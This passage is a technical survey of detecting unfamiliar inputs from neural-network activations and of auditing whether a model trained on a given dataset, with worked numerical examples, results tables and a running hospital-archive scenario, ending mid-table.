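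The residual contains no information about which class an input resembles, so Wang and colleagues combined it with the class scores. They multiplied the residual's length by a constant α and used the result as the score of an extra "unfamiliar" class in the softmax. They chose α so that, over the training images, the average extra score equals the average highest class score. Suppose that average is 7 in the chest-scan network. A scan with class scores of −1, 7 and 4 and a residual of average length then gets an extra score of 7, and the unfamiliar class has a probability of 49%. If the residual is twice as long, the extra score is 14 and the probability is 99.9%. Because an ordinary scan can come close to 50%, the engineer has to base the threshold on the probabilities of familiar scans instead of setting it at 50%.

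On a network trained on ImageNet, the combined score averaged an AUC of 0.909 over four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method. Scores that ignored the classes did well on textures but worse on photographs of plants and animals, where an unfamiliar species may differ only slightly from a familiar one.

### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance summarises each class by a mean and a covariance. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, made no assumption about the shape of the classes. They stored the activation vectors of the training images, dividing each by its length so that only its direction remained. They rescaled the new image's vector in the same way and scored the image by the distance to the k-th closest stored vector. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

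Without the division by length, FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher. Familiar images tended to have longer activations, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction. At an angle of 10 degrees, two vectors of length 20 are 3.5 units apart, while two of length 5 are 0.9 apart. Undivided activations could therefore make familiar images look more isolated than unfamiliar ones.

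With a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. Results varied widely between datasets. The Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers (9% against 28%), but on photographs of places it accepted 84% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 48% for the nearest-neighbour score. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 55% and the Mahalanobis distance 87%. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor Mahalanobis result to ImageNet's larger number of classes and more complex data, which fit the Gaussian assumption less well. A random 1% of the training activations worked about as well as all of them.

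Nearest-neighbour distances are less informative in spaces with very many dimensions, because random points there tend to be almost equally far from each other. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, give the example of 50,000 random points in a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube that captures ten of them needs sides of about 0.996, so it is nearly as wide as the whole space. Real activations are far from uniformly random, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. When Ghosal and colleagues trained a network to base each class score on only the features most relevant to that class, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 47% to 31%. Their method requires control over training, so it cannot be applied to a finished model.

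### The length of an activation

Sun and colleagues discarded activation length, but other researchers have used it as the score. A longer activation in the right direction widens the gaps between class scores, so training pushes the network to produce long activations for training images but not for unfamiliar ones. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) measured length at a block of layers. To choose the block without any unfamiliar data, it altered familiar images to create artificial outliers and picked the block where activation length differed most between the original and altered images.

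However, the pattern is not reliable. The same study notes that meaningless images can also activate a network strongly. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) investigated why the Mahalanobis distance worked so well for some networks and so badly for others, and found that variation in length hurts detection more than it helps in many newer networks.

### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein tested 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were not always better at detecting unfamiliar images. SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but with the Mahalanobis distance it accepted 58% of the unfamiliar images in NINCO, a set that its makers had checked for stray familiar images. A vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy accepted only 31%.

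SwinV2-B fitted the Gaussian assumption less well than the vision transformer did. If activations with hundreds of numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, their lengths should hardly vary within a class, because the random variations largely average out across so many numbers. SwinV2-B's lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them. Its classes also had different amounts of spread, so a single covariance could not describe them all. The class covariances deviated from the shared one by 0.26 in SwinV2-B and by 0.05 in the vision transformer, according to Müller and Hein's measure.

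Using a shared variance distorts distances when classes differ in spread. Suppose one class has long activations with variance 4 along some direction, and an equally large class has short activations with variance 0.25. The shared variance is their average, 2.125. An unfamiliar input 2 units from the mean of the short class is four of that class's standard deviations away, but its squared distance under the shared variance is only 1.9. A familiar input 4 units from the mean of the long class is only two of that class's standard deviations away, but its squared distance is 7.5, so the detector ranks it as less familiar than the unfamiliar input.

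With SwinV2-B, images with short activations received small distances whether they were familiar or not, so the detector missed the unfamiliar ones. This also explains some surprising failures on very simple inputs. For example, the detector accepts an image of a single flat colour as normal because the image activates the network weakly.

The remedy is to divide every activation by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. In the chest-scan network, (2, 0, 3, 1) has a length of about 3.74 and becomes (0.53, 0, 0.80, 0.27). After this step, the deviation between SwinV2-B's class covariances and the shared covariance fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and its FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58% to 31%. The average FPR95 over all 44 networks and five sets of unfamiliar images fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with artificial images such as noise, and on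 SwinV2-B the original distance failed 10 of them while the new version failed none.

Dividing by length did not help three of the networks. Two were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of image alterations and other methods to reduce overfitting, and their lengths were already even. For one of them, FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. These exceptions support the explanation, since correcting for uneven lengths should have little effect when the lengths are even.

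### MahaVar

Mahalanobis++ still uses only the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon added the variance of the distances to all classes, which tends to be higher for familiar images because they lie close to a single class mean. Their familiarity score is α times this variance minus the smallest distance, again computed after dividing activations by their length.

Suppose one input has squared distances of 3, 20 and 20 to the three classes (variance about 64), and another has 3, 8 and 10 (variance about 9). Mahalanobis++ would treat them as equally familiar because their smallest squared distance is the same. With α at 0.1, the first scores about 3.4 and the second about −2.1.

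Kim and Yoon tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ImageNet figures below are averages over three networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, and the CIFAR figures are averages over six sets.

| Training data | Measure | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUC | 0.881 | 0.908 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 66.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUC | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.838 |
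| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 90.7% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet | AUC | 0.802 | 0.878 | 0.886 |
| ImageNet | FPR95 | 62.9% | 47.4% | 44.7% |

Of the 17 methods in the main comparison, MahaVar had the best averages on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but nearest-neighbour distance had a higher AUC on CIFAR-10 (0.918). Most of the improvement over the original distance came from dividing by length, and the variance term added a smaller gain. The variance alone was a poor detector, with an AUC of 0.60 on ImageNet.

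The gain also depended on the network. It was 1.2 percentage points of AUC for the two networks whose activations contain more numbers than ImageNet has classes, and 0.3 points for the vision transformer, whose activations contain too few for full neural collapse. Setting the weight α too high made the results worse. Kim and Yoon chose α using validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the five test sets.

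### Unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones

The averages combine easy cases, which researchers call far-OOD, with hard ones, called near-OOD. With MahaVar on ImageNet, FPR95 was 16% for iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, and 76% for SSB-Hard, which contains classes chosen to resemble those in ImageNet. In Ghosal and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance accepted 19% of far-OOD images and 58% of near-OOD images, while the original Mahalanobis distance accepted 45% and 88%. A hospital would probably face near-OOD inputs, such as a chest scan that shows a disease missing from the training data.

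*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) describes a variant of the Mahalanobis distance designed for near-OOD inputs. The variant fits one more Gaussian to all the training activations, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. This cancels deviations unrelated to the classes.

The two-number example shows a drawback of the subtraction. The Gaussian for all the data has mean (2, 0) and variances 5 and 0.25. The squared distance from it is 0 for the point (2, 0) and 16.8 for (0, 2). The relative distances are therefore 4 − 0 = 4 and 16 − 16.8 = −0.8, so (0, 2), the stranger point, now looks more familiar. The subtraction removes the signal that Kamoi and Kobayashi found so useful for far-OOD inputs. In Müller and Hein's comparison, the relative distance did better than the original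 on NINCO with SwinV2-B (48% against 58%, where lower is better). Once they divided by length, however, the relative version was worse on average over the five datasets (38.9% against 34.9%).

The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the type of model and how far the inputs are from its training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* grouped unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by that distance, measured with a separate image-and-text model. For convolutional networks, an older standard design for images, scores based on the gaps between class scores did best on near inputs. Scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive as the distance increased. For fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading methods mostly measured residuals or how well the main training directions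 could reconstruct an activation.

The study also tested whether eight measures of a network's neural collapse could predict which detectors would suit it, without using any unfamiliar data for that network. The predictor was fitted to one network design and applied to another. Choosing from its shortlist cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the best single method. That calculation assumes the best method on the shortlist is chosen, so an engineer would still have to work out which one that is.

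Small, deliberate changes to an input can also defeat these detectors, making an unfamiliar image look familiar or the reverse, as Fort showed.

### The effect of pretraining

Many image networks are pretrained on a large, general collection before they are trained on the dataset of interest. Pretraining strongly affects how well the activations reveal unfamiliar inputs. Separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 is a near-OOD task, because the two collections look alike and differ only in what they show. Fort reports an AUC of 0.98 on this task with the Mahalanobis distance on a large pretrained vision transformer, compared with about 0.96 for people.

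Müller and Hein tested several networks both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of the usual ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 for Mahalanobis++, averaged over five datasets.

| Network | With ImageNet-21k | Without ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 21.0% | 37.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 26.7% | 40.1% |
| DeiT3-B | 32.5% | 46.7% |
| ViT-B | 28.3% | 48.0% |

Other training settings may differ between the versions, but the gaps are larger than the average gain from dividing by length. A detector's result therefore depends partly on data that the benchmark does not count as training data.

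Pretraining also makes it less clear which images are unfamiliar to a network. Wang and colleagues note that some earlier sets of unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-21k. If a network was pretrained on that collection, a benchmark could count an image as unfamiliar even though the network had trained on it.

Some images are also simply mislabeled as unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues found that many images in two popular sets of unfamiliar scenes were indistinguishable from ImageNet images, and that a texture set included a "bubbly" category even though ImageNet has a class for bubbles. When a detector correctly accepts such an image as familiar, the benchmark counts an error.

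### The best layer depends on the anomaly

Most of these methods use the penultimate layer, although Lee and colleagues had already found that earlier layers often gave better results. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tested the choice of layer on chest X-rays in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. They trained an 18-layer network to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, pasted a grey square onto some of the unused scans, and measured the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network. The distance detected the square best at earlier layers and poorly at the last hidden layer. When they replaced the square with a white ring, a different depth worked best.

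They then tried two realistic anomalies. For the first, they labelled half of the frontal scans in a large public collection by hand. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs using only scans without medical devices, then tested whether the distance could pick out scans with pacemakers. For the second, they trained only on men's scans and used women's scans as the unfamiliar data. The table shows the AUC for two network designs.

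| Anomaly | Network | Last hidden layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | ResNet18 | 0.571 | 0.751 |
| Pacemaker | VGG16 | 0.558 | 0.764 |
| Women's scans | ResNet18 | 0.556 | 0.722 |
| Women's scans | VGG16 | 0.552 | 0.763 |

At the last hidden layer, the detector was barely better than guessing. Information about a pacemaker is of little use for detecting fluid, so the difference it makes to the activations may fade before the last layer. The best-layer figures are a theoretical upper limit, however, because Anthony and Kamnitsas found those layers by testing on the anomalies themselves. The best layer in ResNet18 also differed between pacemakers and women's scans, so choosing a layer for one anomaly could weaken detection of the other.

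Summing the distances from all layers of ResNet18 gave an AUC of 0.645 for pacemakers, and leaving out the last hidden layer raised it to 0.714. Anthony and Kamnitsas then proposed using four detectors at different depths and flagging a scan if any one of them classifies it as unusual. With thresholds tuned for both anomalies, this system had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar scans) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted combination of layers. The thresholds couldn't be tuned this way for an unforeseen anomaly, because there would be no examples of it.

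### Unfamiliar inputs and unused inputs

The familiar images in these benchmarks come from the test set, so the network never trained on them. A good detector should still accept them because they resemble the training data. Suppose a detector gives every CIFAR-10 image a score of 1, whether or not the network trained on it, and every house-number image a score of 0. Its AUC is 1.0 on the benchmark but 0.5 for separating CIFAR-10 training images from test images.

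The detectors also need information that an outside investigator usually lacks. They use activations from the training data, either to compute the class means and covariance or to store as neighbours. A developer has these activations and can build a warning system, but a hospital that suspects a company of using its archive does not have them. If the hospital had the company's full training set, it could look for its scans there.

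Even a developer's detector will flag some training images, such as rare or mislabelled ones. If the company's detector flags one of the hospital's scans, doctors have reason to distrust the diagnosis, but the company may still have trained on that scan.

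## Training with and without a dataset: can an auditor tell the difference?

Researchers can check whether a test detects the use of a dataset by training one model on data that includes it and another on data that leaves it out, then running the test on both. Because they know what each model trained on, they can count the test's mistakes. The auditor in these experiments already has a candidate dataset, which makes the task easier than describing the training data from the model alone.

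How much the experiment can show depends on the second model's training data. If the first model trains on the hospital's archive and the second on photographs of dogs, almost any test will separate the two, but the same test might wrongly flag a company's model that was trained on similar scans from another hospital. A stricter experiment trains the second model on other scans from the same source. Researchers can also control for similarity within a single model by comparing its responses to the archive with its responses to matching scans that the company could not have used.

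Most tests of this kind use only a model's outputs, because auditors rarely get the weights.

### Comparing confidence scores

*Déjà Vu* includes a single-image experiment on networks with their top layers removed, but its dataset-level test uses only outputs. Sablayrolles and colleagues recorded the highest softmax probability for each image, which they call the network's confidence. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) distance between two groups of images is the largest difference between the shares of each group with confidence at or below the same level. If 50% of the archive's scans have a confidence of at most 0.99, compared with 62% of unused scans, and the difference is no larger at any other level, the distance is 0.12.

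In their first experiment, Sablayrolles and colleagues assigned a group of images to whichever of two sources had the closer curve. They needed 10 to 20 images to separate the ImageNet training set from an unrelated photo collection, but about 500 to separate it from the validation set. Ten to twenty images were also enough to separate the training set from images of ImageNet's other classes, which were collected the same way. A difference in subject matter can therefore make the task easy even when the collection methods match.

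In the second experiment, Sablayrolles and colleagues tried to detect cheating. ImageNet's validation labels are public, so a competitor could inflate a reported score by training on some of the validation images. The researchers trained networks on the usual training set plus 1 to 20 of the 50 validation images in each class. They then compared each network's confidence on the whole validation set with its confidence on the test set, whose labels are secret. If a network has trained on no validation images, the two sets of confidence values should differ only by chance.

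For large groups of n and m images, chance alone produces a K-S distance above t with probability α, where

t = c(α) √((n + m)/(nm)) and c(α) = √(−½ ln(α/2)).

With 500 images in each group and α at 5%, c(α) is √(−½ ln 0.025), or about 1.358, and the other factor is √(1,000/250,000), or about 0.063. The threshold is their product, 0.086, so the distance of 0.12 in the example above would be significant. With 5,000 images in each group, the threshold falls to 0.027.

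The table shows p-values for different numbers of leaked validation images per class. Each p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the one observed by chance.

| Network | 1 image | 2 images | 5 images | 10 or 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.888 | 0.228 | 0.068 | below 0.0001 |
| VGG-16 | 0.494 | 0.107 | 0.014 | below 0.0001 |

The leak is clear with ten images per class. With five, the VGG-16 result would be significant at the 5% level, but Sablayrolles and colleagues treat it as inconclusive.

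Small leaks are hard to detect because the unused images dilute the signal. Suppose the network trained on a share s of the validation images, and the curves for used and unused images differ by at most g. The curve for the whole validation set then differs from the test curve by at most s × g. Ten images per class is a fifth of the validation set, so the gap is at most a fifth of g. Halving s halves the gap, and the auditor then needs four times as many images to detect it, because the detection threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images.

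This design is strong because the validation and test images have the same origin. However, the experiment did not include a network with no leakage, so the estimated false-alarm rate relies on the formula and the assumption that the two sets are equally difficult.

### Calibrating for overlapping sources

A hospital that leaves a joint project may not have a matching set of scans that the model definitely never used. Liu and Tsaftaris therefore get their points of comparison by training new models. Their test also uses only outputs, and the new models copy the design of the company's network:

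1. Train a query model on the hospital's archive.
2. Train a calibration model on data for the same task that shares no scans with the archive.
3. Give the archive to both new models and to the company's model, and record the probability that each assigns to the correct class.
4. Measure the K-S distance between the query model's probabilities and the company's model's.
5. Divide it by the K-S distance between the query model's probabilities and the calibration model's.

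If the ratio is below 1, the company's model responds to the archive more like a model trained on it than the calibration model does. Liu and Tsaftaris take this as evidence that the company's model retains the archive. If the ratio is 1 or more, they conclude that the company's model has forgotten it.

"Penultimate-Layer Activations as Fingerprints of a Model's Training Data" first used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, as the archive and the house numbers in SVHN for calibration. The distance was 0.596 for the calibration model and 0.056 for a model trained on SVHN plus 10% of MNIST, a ratio of 0.056/0.596 = 0.094. Models trained on half or three quarters of SVHN, with no MNIST images, had ratios of 1.12 and 1.09. A model trained on the objects and animals in CIFAR-10 had a ratio of 1.61.

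Liu and Tsaftaris also used heart scans of 150 patients from MRI machines of two magnetic strengths. They treated the stronger machine's images as the archive and used the weaker machine's for calibration. Training on the weaker machine's images plus 10% of the archive gave a ratio of 0.75, and adding the whole archive gave 0.13. Training on half or three quarters of the weaker machine's images, with none of the archive, gave ratios of 1.15 and 1.03. The test was right every time, though 1.03 is close to the threshold.

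In both experiments, however, the models that had not used the archive were trained on data from a visibly different source. A network trained only on house numbers has had no training on handwriting, and 6,000 MNIST images are probably enough for it to learn to read handwritten digits. The ratio of 0.094 could simply reflect that learning, and a model trained on different MNIST images might have had a similar ratio.

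### Unused data from the same source

Huang, Li and Li (2021), in *EMA*, tested that case. They trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST images, divided into five folds of 2,000. They calculated Liu and Tsaftaris's ratio for each fold, for 2,000 MNIST images that the network had not used, and for 2,000 images of house numbers. For calibration they used 1,000 other MNIST images, and they rotated or added noise to some of these to imitate a poor calibration set.

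They did the same with chest X-rays, training a network to recognise pneumonia from 4,000 images in five folds of 800. The unused data were 800 images from the same collection and 800 children's X-rays from another. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the test classifies the data as used.

| Data under test | Used in training? | Digits, 10% of calibration images corrupted | Digits, 50% corrupted | X-rays, none corrupted |
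|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five training folds | Yes | 0.95 to 0.96 | 1.04 to 1.07 | 1.19 to 1.23 |
| Same collection | No | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Different collection | No | 2.59 | 2.62 | 0.53 |

The test classified the unused MNIST images as used even with a nearly clean calibration set. Their ratio was also lower than that of any training fold, so moving the threshold would not help. With half the calibration images corrupted, the test also misclassified all five training folds. It misclassified all seven X-ray sets even with clean calibration images.

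Huang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the ratio. When the archive closely resembles the training data, the numerator is small whether or not the company used the archive. When the calibration set is poor, the denominator can be small, which pushes the ratio above 1. They suggest that the X-ray results were worse because the network had only two classes, so its outputs contained less information.

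Their own method, Ensembled Membership Auditing (EMA), also uses only outputs. The auditor trains a calibration model to set thresholds on three measures: whether the prediction is correct, how probable the correct class is, and how concentrated the probabilities are. An image counts as a member if it reaches at least one threshold. The auditor labels members 1 and non-members 0, then uses a t-test to compare these labels with a list of ones. If the p-value is 0.1 or less, the auditor concludes that the model did not train on the dataset. EMA was right about every dataset in both experiments.

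The last step is fragile, though. When a few images in a large dataset miss every threshold, the t-statistic is roughly the square root of their number. Three such images out of 2,000 give a t-statistic of about 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.08, which is enough to clear the company under EMA. A company that trained on 90% of an archive could therefore pass easily.

Small datasets cause the opposite error. EMA starts by assuming that the company used the data, and a small dataset may not provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. When Huang and colleagues tested only 20 unused MNIST images, EMA wrongly concluded that the network had trained on them, regardless of the calibration set's quality.

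### Pooling weak evidence

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) wrote *Dataset Inference* to help a developer prove that someone had stolen a model or its training data. They start by assuming that the suspect model has no connection to the developer's data, then look for evidence against this. They measure how far an example is from the model's decision boundaries, since training tends to push boundaries away from training examples. With access to the weights, they use gradients to find the shortest way across a boundary. Without the weights, they change the input step by step until the predicted label changes, and neither method reads hidden activations.

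A second model turns these distances into a score for each example, and a statistical test compares the scores of the owner's training examples with those of unused examples from the same source. On four image datasets, Maini and colleagues detected theft with more than 99% confidence while revealing only 50 training examples.

A simple linear model helps explain why an auditor may be able to detect training from a whole dataset when a single example is not enough. Each example consists of some informative numbers and D noise values, each with variance σ². The model makes one pass over m training examples, adding each to its weights with a sign that depends on the class. Because the weights include its noise, a training example lies farther from the decision boundary than an unused one, by Dσ² on average. The noise from the other examples also shifts this distance at random, with a standard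 deviation of about σ²√(Dm).

Maini and colleagues consider 50,000 examples with 900 noise numbers each. If σ² is 1, the systematic shift is 900 and the random variation is about 6,700, so a test on a single example is right less than 54% of the time. Averaging over 50,000 unused examples reduces the random variation to about 30, but training examples are still about 900 farther from the boundary on average, so a test that pools the whole dataset would almost never be wrong.

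The calculation depends on unused examples that match the training examples in every other respect, and real networks are not linear. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) showed, in theory and in experiments, that the method can lead to false accusations against a developer who trained on separate data from the same distribution. The paper concludes that the method is suitable only when a dataset's distribution is clearly unique, which would rule out its use in many disputes between hospitals with similar scanners and patients. It also showed that someone who has stolen a model can avoid detection through adversarial training, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs but lowers its accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points.

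### Densities of encoder representations

Self-supervised image encoders train without labels and produce a vector for each image instead of class scores, so they have no decision boundaries to measure. In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022) therefore adapted dataset inference to use the vectors themselves. These vectors are hidden representations because other models build on them, but they are also the encoder's outputs, so a paying customer may receive them. Dziedzic and colleagues assume that a neutral arbitrator has access to the encoder and the private training data.

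The arbitrator splits the private data into two parts and passes both through the suspect encoder, along with unused images from the same distribution. The arbitrator then fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped curves, to the vectors of the first part and calculates how probable the other vectors are under this mixture. If the encoder trained on the private data, the second part should fit better than the unused images, because training has shaped the vectors of both parts in the same way. A t-test checks whether the difference in average log-probability is larger than chance would produce. The split is necessary because, with any encoder, the mixture would fit the images used to build it unusually well.

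The table shows the p-values for three private datasets. The independent encoders were trained on other collections. The stolen copies were trained to imitate the original encoder's vectors, using images from four collections.

| Private data | Original encoder | Stolen copies | Independent encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 × 10⁻⁸² | 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.040 | 0.30 and 0.37 |
| SVHN | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ to 0.010 | 0.48 and 0.62 |
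| ImageNet | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.0003 | 0.075 and 0.54 |

At a 5% threshold, every result is correct. Some stolen copies never received an image from the private dataset and got information about it only through the original encoder's vectors. A positive result therefore cannot show whether a company trained on a dataset directly or copied a model that had.

SVHN's official training and test sets differ in distribution, so a test could have separated them even if training had no effect. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore merged the two sets and divided them again at random into training and unused images. An encoder trained on other images from the same source should then respond to both parts alike. However, the experiment did not include such an encoder, even though the original method can produce false accusations in that case.

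The arbitrator fits the mixture to the suspect encoder's own vectors, so the features need not be in the same order as another encoder's. Shuffling the numbers in a stolen encoder's vectors, adding zeros or applying a linear transformation left every p-value below 0.01.

The results were less stable for weaker copies. When a thief copied the ImageNet encoder using images from CIFAR-10, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁰ after 10,000 queries, 0.09 after 30,000 and 0.0001 after 50,000. Dziedzic and colleagues treat a high p-value as inconclusive rather than as proof that an encoder wasn't stolen, and acknowledge that the test could also flag an independent encoder.

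### Keywords and class weights

*idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's last hidden states and the weights of its final layer to look for associations between words and classes that are particular to one dataset. For example, "exam" might appear mostly in sentences expressing fear in one collection of emotional text, and mostly in sentences expressing sadness in another.

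The auditor first trains a reference model on the target dataset, starting from the same pretrained model that the developer used. The next step is to extract up to 5,000 keywords of one to three words. For each keyword u, the auditor records e_u, the model's hidden state at the keyword's last token. For each class y, w_y is the matching row of the final layer's weights. The association between them is

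C(u, y) = cos(e_u, w_y) − min over all classes y′ of cos(e_u, w_y′).

If the cosines for "exam" are 0.5 for fear, 0.2 for sadness and −0.1 for happiness, the associations are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Gobeajă and colleagues call the list of all associations a semantic correlation descriptor. The membership score is the Pearson correlation between the inspected model's descriptor and the reference model's, and a high score suggests that the developer used the dataset. Reordering the neurons of the last hidden layer rearranges e_u and w_y in the same way, so the cosines do not change.

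Gobeajă and colleagues worked with a very small language model of 14 million parameters and three groups of datasets:

- Three collections of English text by non-native speakers, in which the model had to identify the writer's first language from five options.
- Four collections of emotional text, with labels reduced to nine shared emotions.
- Five sets of sentences from medical abstracts, in which the model had to identify each sentence's role, such as methods or results. All the sentences come from one large collection, which they divided by topic.

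In each group, the researchers trained one model on all the datasets and other models that each left out one dataset. For each target dataset, they compared the full model's score with that of the model trained without it. They also ran four existing membership tests, which they adapted to score whole datasets in a similar way. Three of these tests use a model's outputs, and one uses information from inside the model.

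| Group | AUC of idSCD | Difference from the best existing test |
|---|---|---|
| First language | 0.911 | About 3% lower |
| Emotion | 0.980 | About 8% higher |
| Medical topics | 0.951 | More than 60% higher |

These differences are relative, so the best existing test would have an AUC of about 0.94 on first language, 0.91 on emotion and at most 0.59 on medical topics. The medical result is less impressive than it looks because dividing the abstracts by topic gave each dataset its own vocabulary, which Gobeajă and colleagues acknowledge favours their method. The AUCs also come from few models. In the first-language group, one full model and three partial ones produced 18 positive and 18 negative scores, because each comparison gave one score for the whole dataset and one for each class.

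In these experiments, each model's keywords appear to come from its own training text, and any keyword missing from that text gets an association of zero. The pattern of zeros could therefore show which datasets a model had trained on, even if its activations did not. An auditor would not have the company's training text, so the test might do worse in practice.

Gobeajă and colleagues attribute the lower first-language result to a smaller keyword overlap between datasets, about 15% compared with 20% in the other groups. Three groups are too few to confirm this, and the emotion datasets had a higher AUC than the medical ones despite slightly less overlap.

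In another experiment, they split each emotion dataset into random halves and trained a model on each half. They also calculated how the full model's descriptor changed when they left out each whole dataset. For each dataset, the descriptors of both half-dataset models matched the change from leaving out that dataset better than the change from leaving out any other. The descriptor is therefore mainly a property of the kind of data, not of the individual examples. If a hospital kept half its archive private and a company trained on the other half, idSCD would probably produce a match for the private half too.

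The need for a reference model limits where auditors can use the test. They need the full target dataset, the inspected model's weights, and the pretrained model it started from. The datasets being compared must also share a set of classes. Training a reference model takes little compute at 14 million parameters, but would take a lot for a large language model.

### Recent tests on larger models

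Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate what fraction of a dataset an image generator used, which can matter in a copyright dispute. They try to do this without training extra models, called shadow models. For one generator with 1.5 billion parameters, they estimate that a single shadow model would take more than 1,500 hours to train on a high-end processor. Their own analysis of 1,000 images took about 42 minutes.

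The test uses scores calculated from the generator's outputs. If a fraction π of the images was in the training data, the scores are a mixture of π parts members (images used in training) and 1 − π parts non-members, and the task is to estimate π. This requires examples of non-members, which a data owner may not have. Łapacz and colleagues create them by using a different type of image generator to make variations of the owner's images. These variations contain faint traces of the generator that made them, so the originals would stand out for reasons unrelated to training. To prevent this, they pass the originals through the same encoding and decoding steps, which leaves similar traces in both groups. The average error for the 1.5-billion-parameter generator was 0.058, so a typical estimate for a half-used dataset would be between 44% and 56%. They did not test datasets that were entirely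 absent from the training data, so the experiment does not show how well the method protects an innocent developer.

Output-only tests can also work for models that make predictions from tables. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on many tables and then predict missing labels in new ones (*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*). The average loss on a table barely separated tables used in training from unused ones, so they combined up to 678 measurements of how predictions change when the auditor alters the input. In one test, the auditor copies rows into the input with false labels. A model trained on the table may still predict the true labels, while other models are more likely to repeat the false ones. The best AUC was 0.99, though results varied by model. An outside auditor who has only known unused tables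 for comparison has to look for a table with unusual measurements, which could have causes other than training.

These experiments mostly assume that the developer does not try to interfere with the audit. However, *DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine auditing methods against deliberate attempts to hide or fake the use of a dataset, and found none of them sufficiently reliable.

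## Random-split experiments: was this example in the training set?

To test whether a method recognises individual training examples, researchers can randomly split one collection, train a model on one part and hold out the other. Apart from their use in training, the two parts then differ only by chance. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, 30% of them from an old machine. If researchers randomly choose half for training, the share of old-machine scans will typically differ by only about one percentage point between the halves, so a method that merely recognises the machine will have an AUC close to 0.5. Random splitting also evens out differences that nobody has noticed, which matching by hand cannot do.

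*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) similarly defines privacy leakage as what someone can learn about the training data from the model but could not learn from models trained on other data from the same distribution.

Related items can still distort a random split. If copies of one scan end up in both halves, the held-out copy looks like a member and the method seems worse than it is. The method can also seem better than it is when the tester trains a classifier on labelled members and non-members. Suppose each patient has several scans, which researchers keep together in one half of the split. If the tester trains the membership classifier on some of a patient's scans and tests it on others, the classifier can recognise the patient and repeat the label, even if the diagnostic model retained nothing.

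Two checks help expose such problems. A blind baseline, which classifies examples as members or non-members without using the model, should do no better than guessing. The membership test should also do no better than guessing when researchers run it on the model as it was before training on the members.

### A network without its last layers

Engineers often take a trained image network, discard its top layers and train new ones for another task. Sablayrolles and colleagues asked whether the remaining layers still reveal which images the original network trained on. They split the images of every ImageNet class evenly into two halves. They held out 50 images per class (50,000 in all) from one half and trained the network on the remaining 600,000 or so. The attacker received the other half as public data, along with the network's lower layers.

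The attacker retrains the missing layers on the public images, then treats the rebuilt network as if it were the original. One simple rule counts an image as a member if the network classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this rule is right with probability

½ + (p_train − p_held-out)/2,

where the two terms in brackets are the network's accuracy on training and held-out images. Accuracies of 95% and 70%, for example, would make the rule right 62.5% of the time. The attacker can also use a threshold on the loss, which takes account of how confident the network is.

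The new layers have never trained on the private images, so if the rebuilt network does better on those images than on the held-out ones, the advantage must come from the layers the attacker received.

The table shows how often the attack was right, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures for the complete network use the loss threshold. Augmentation means randomly altering the images during training, here by mirroring and cropping them.

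| Augmentation | Layers replaced | ResNet-101 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
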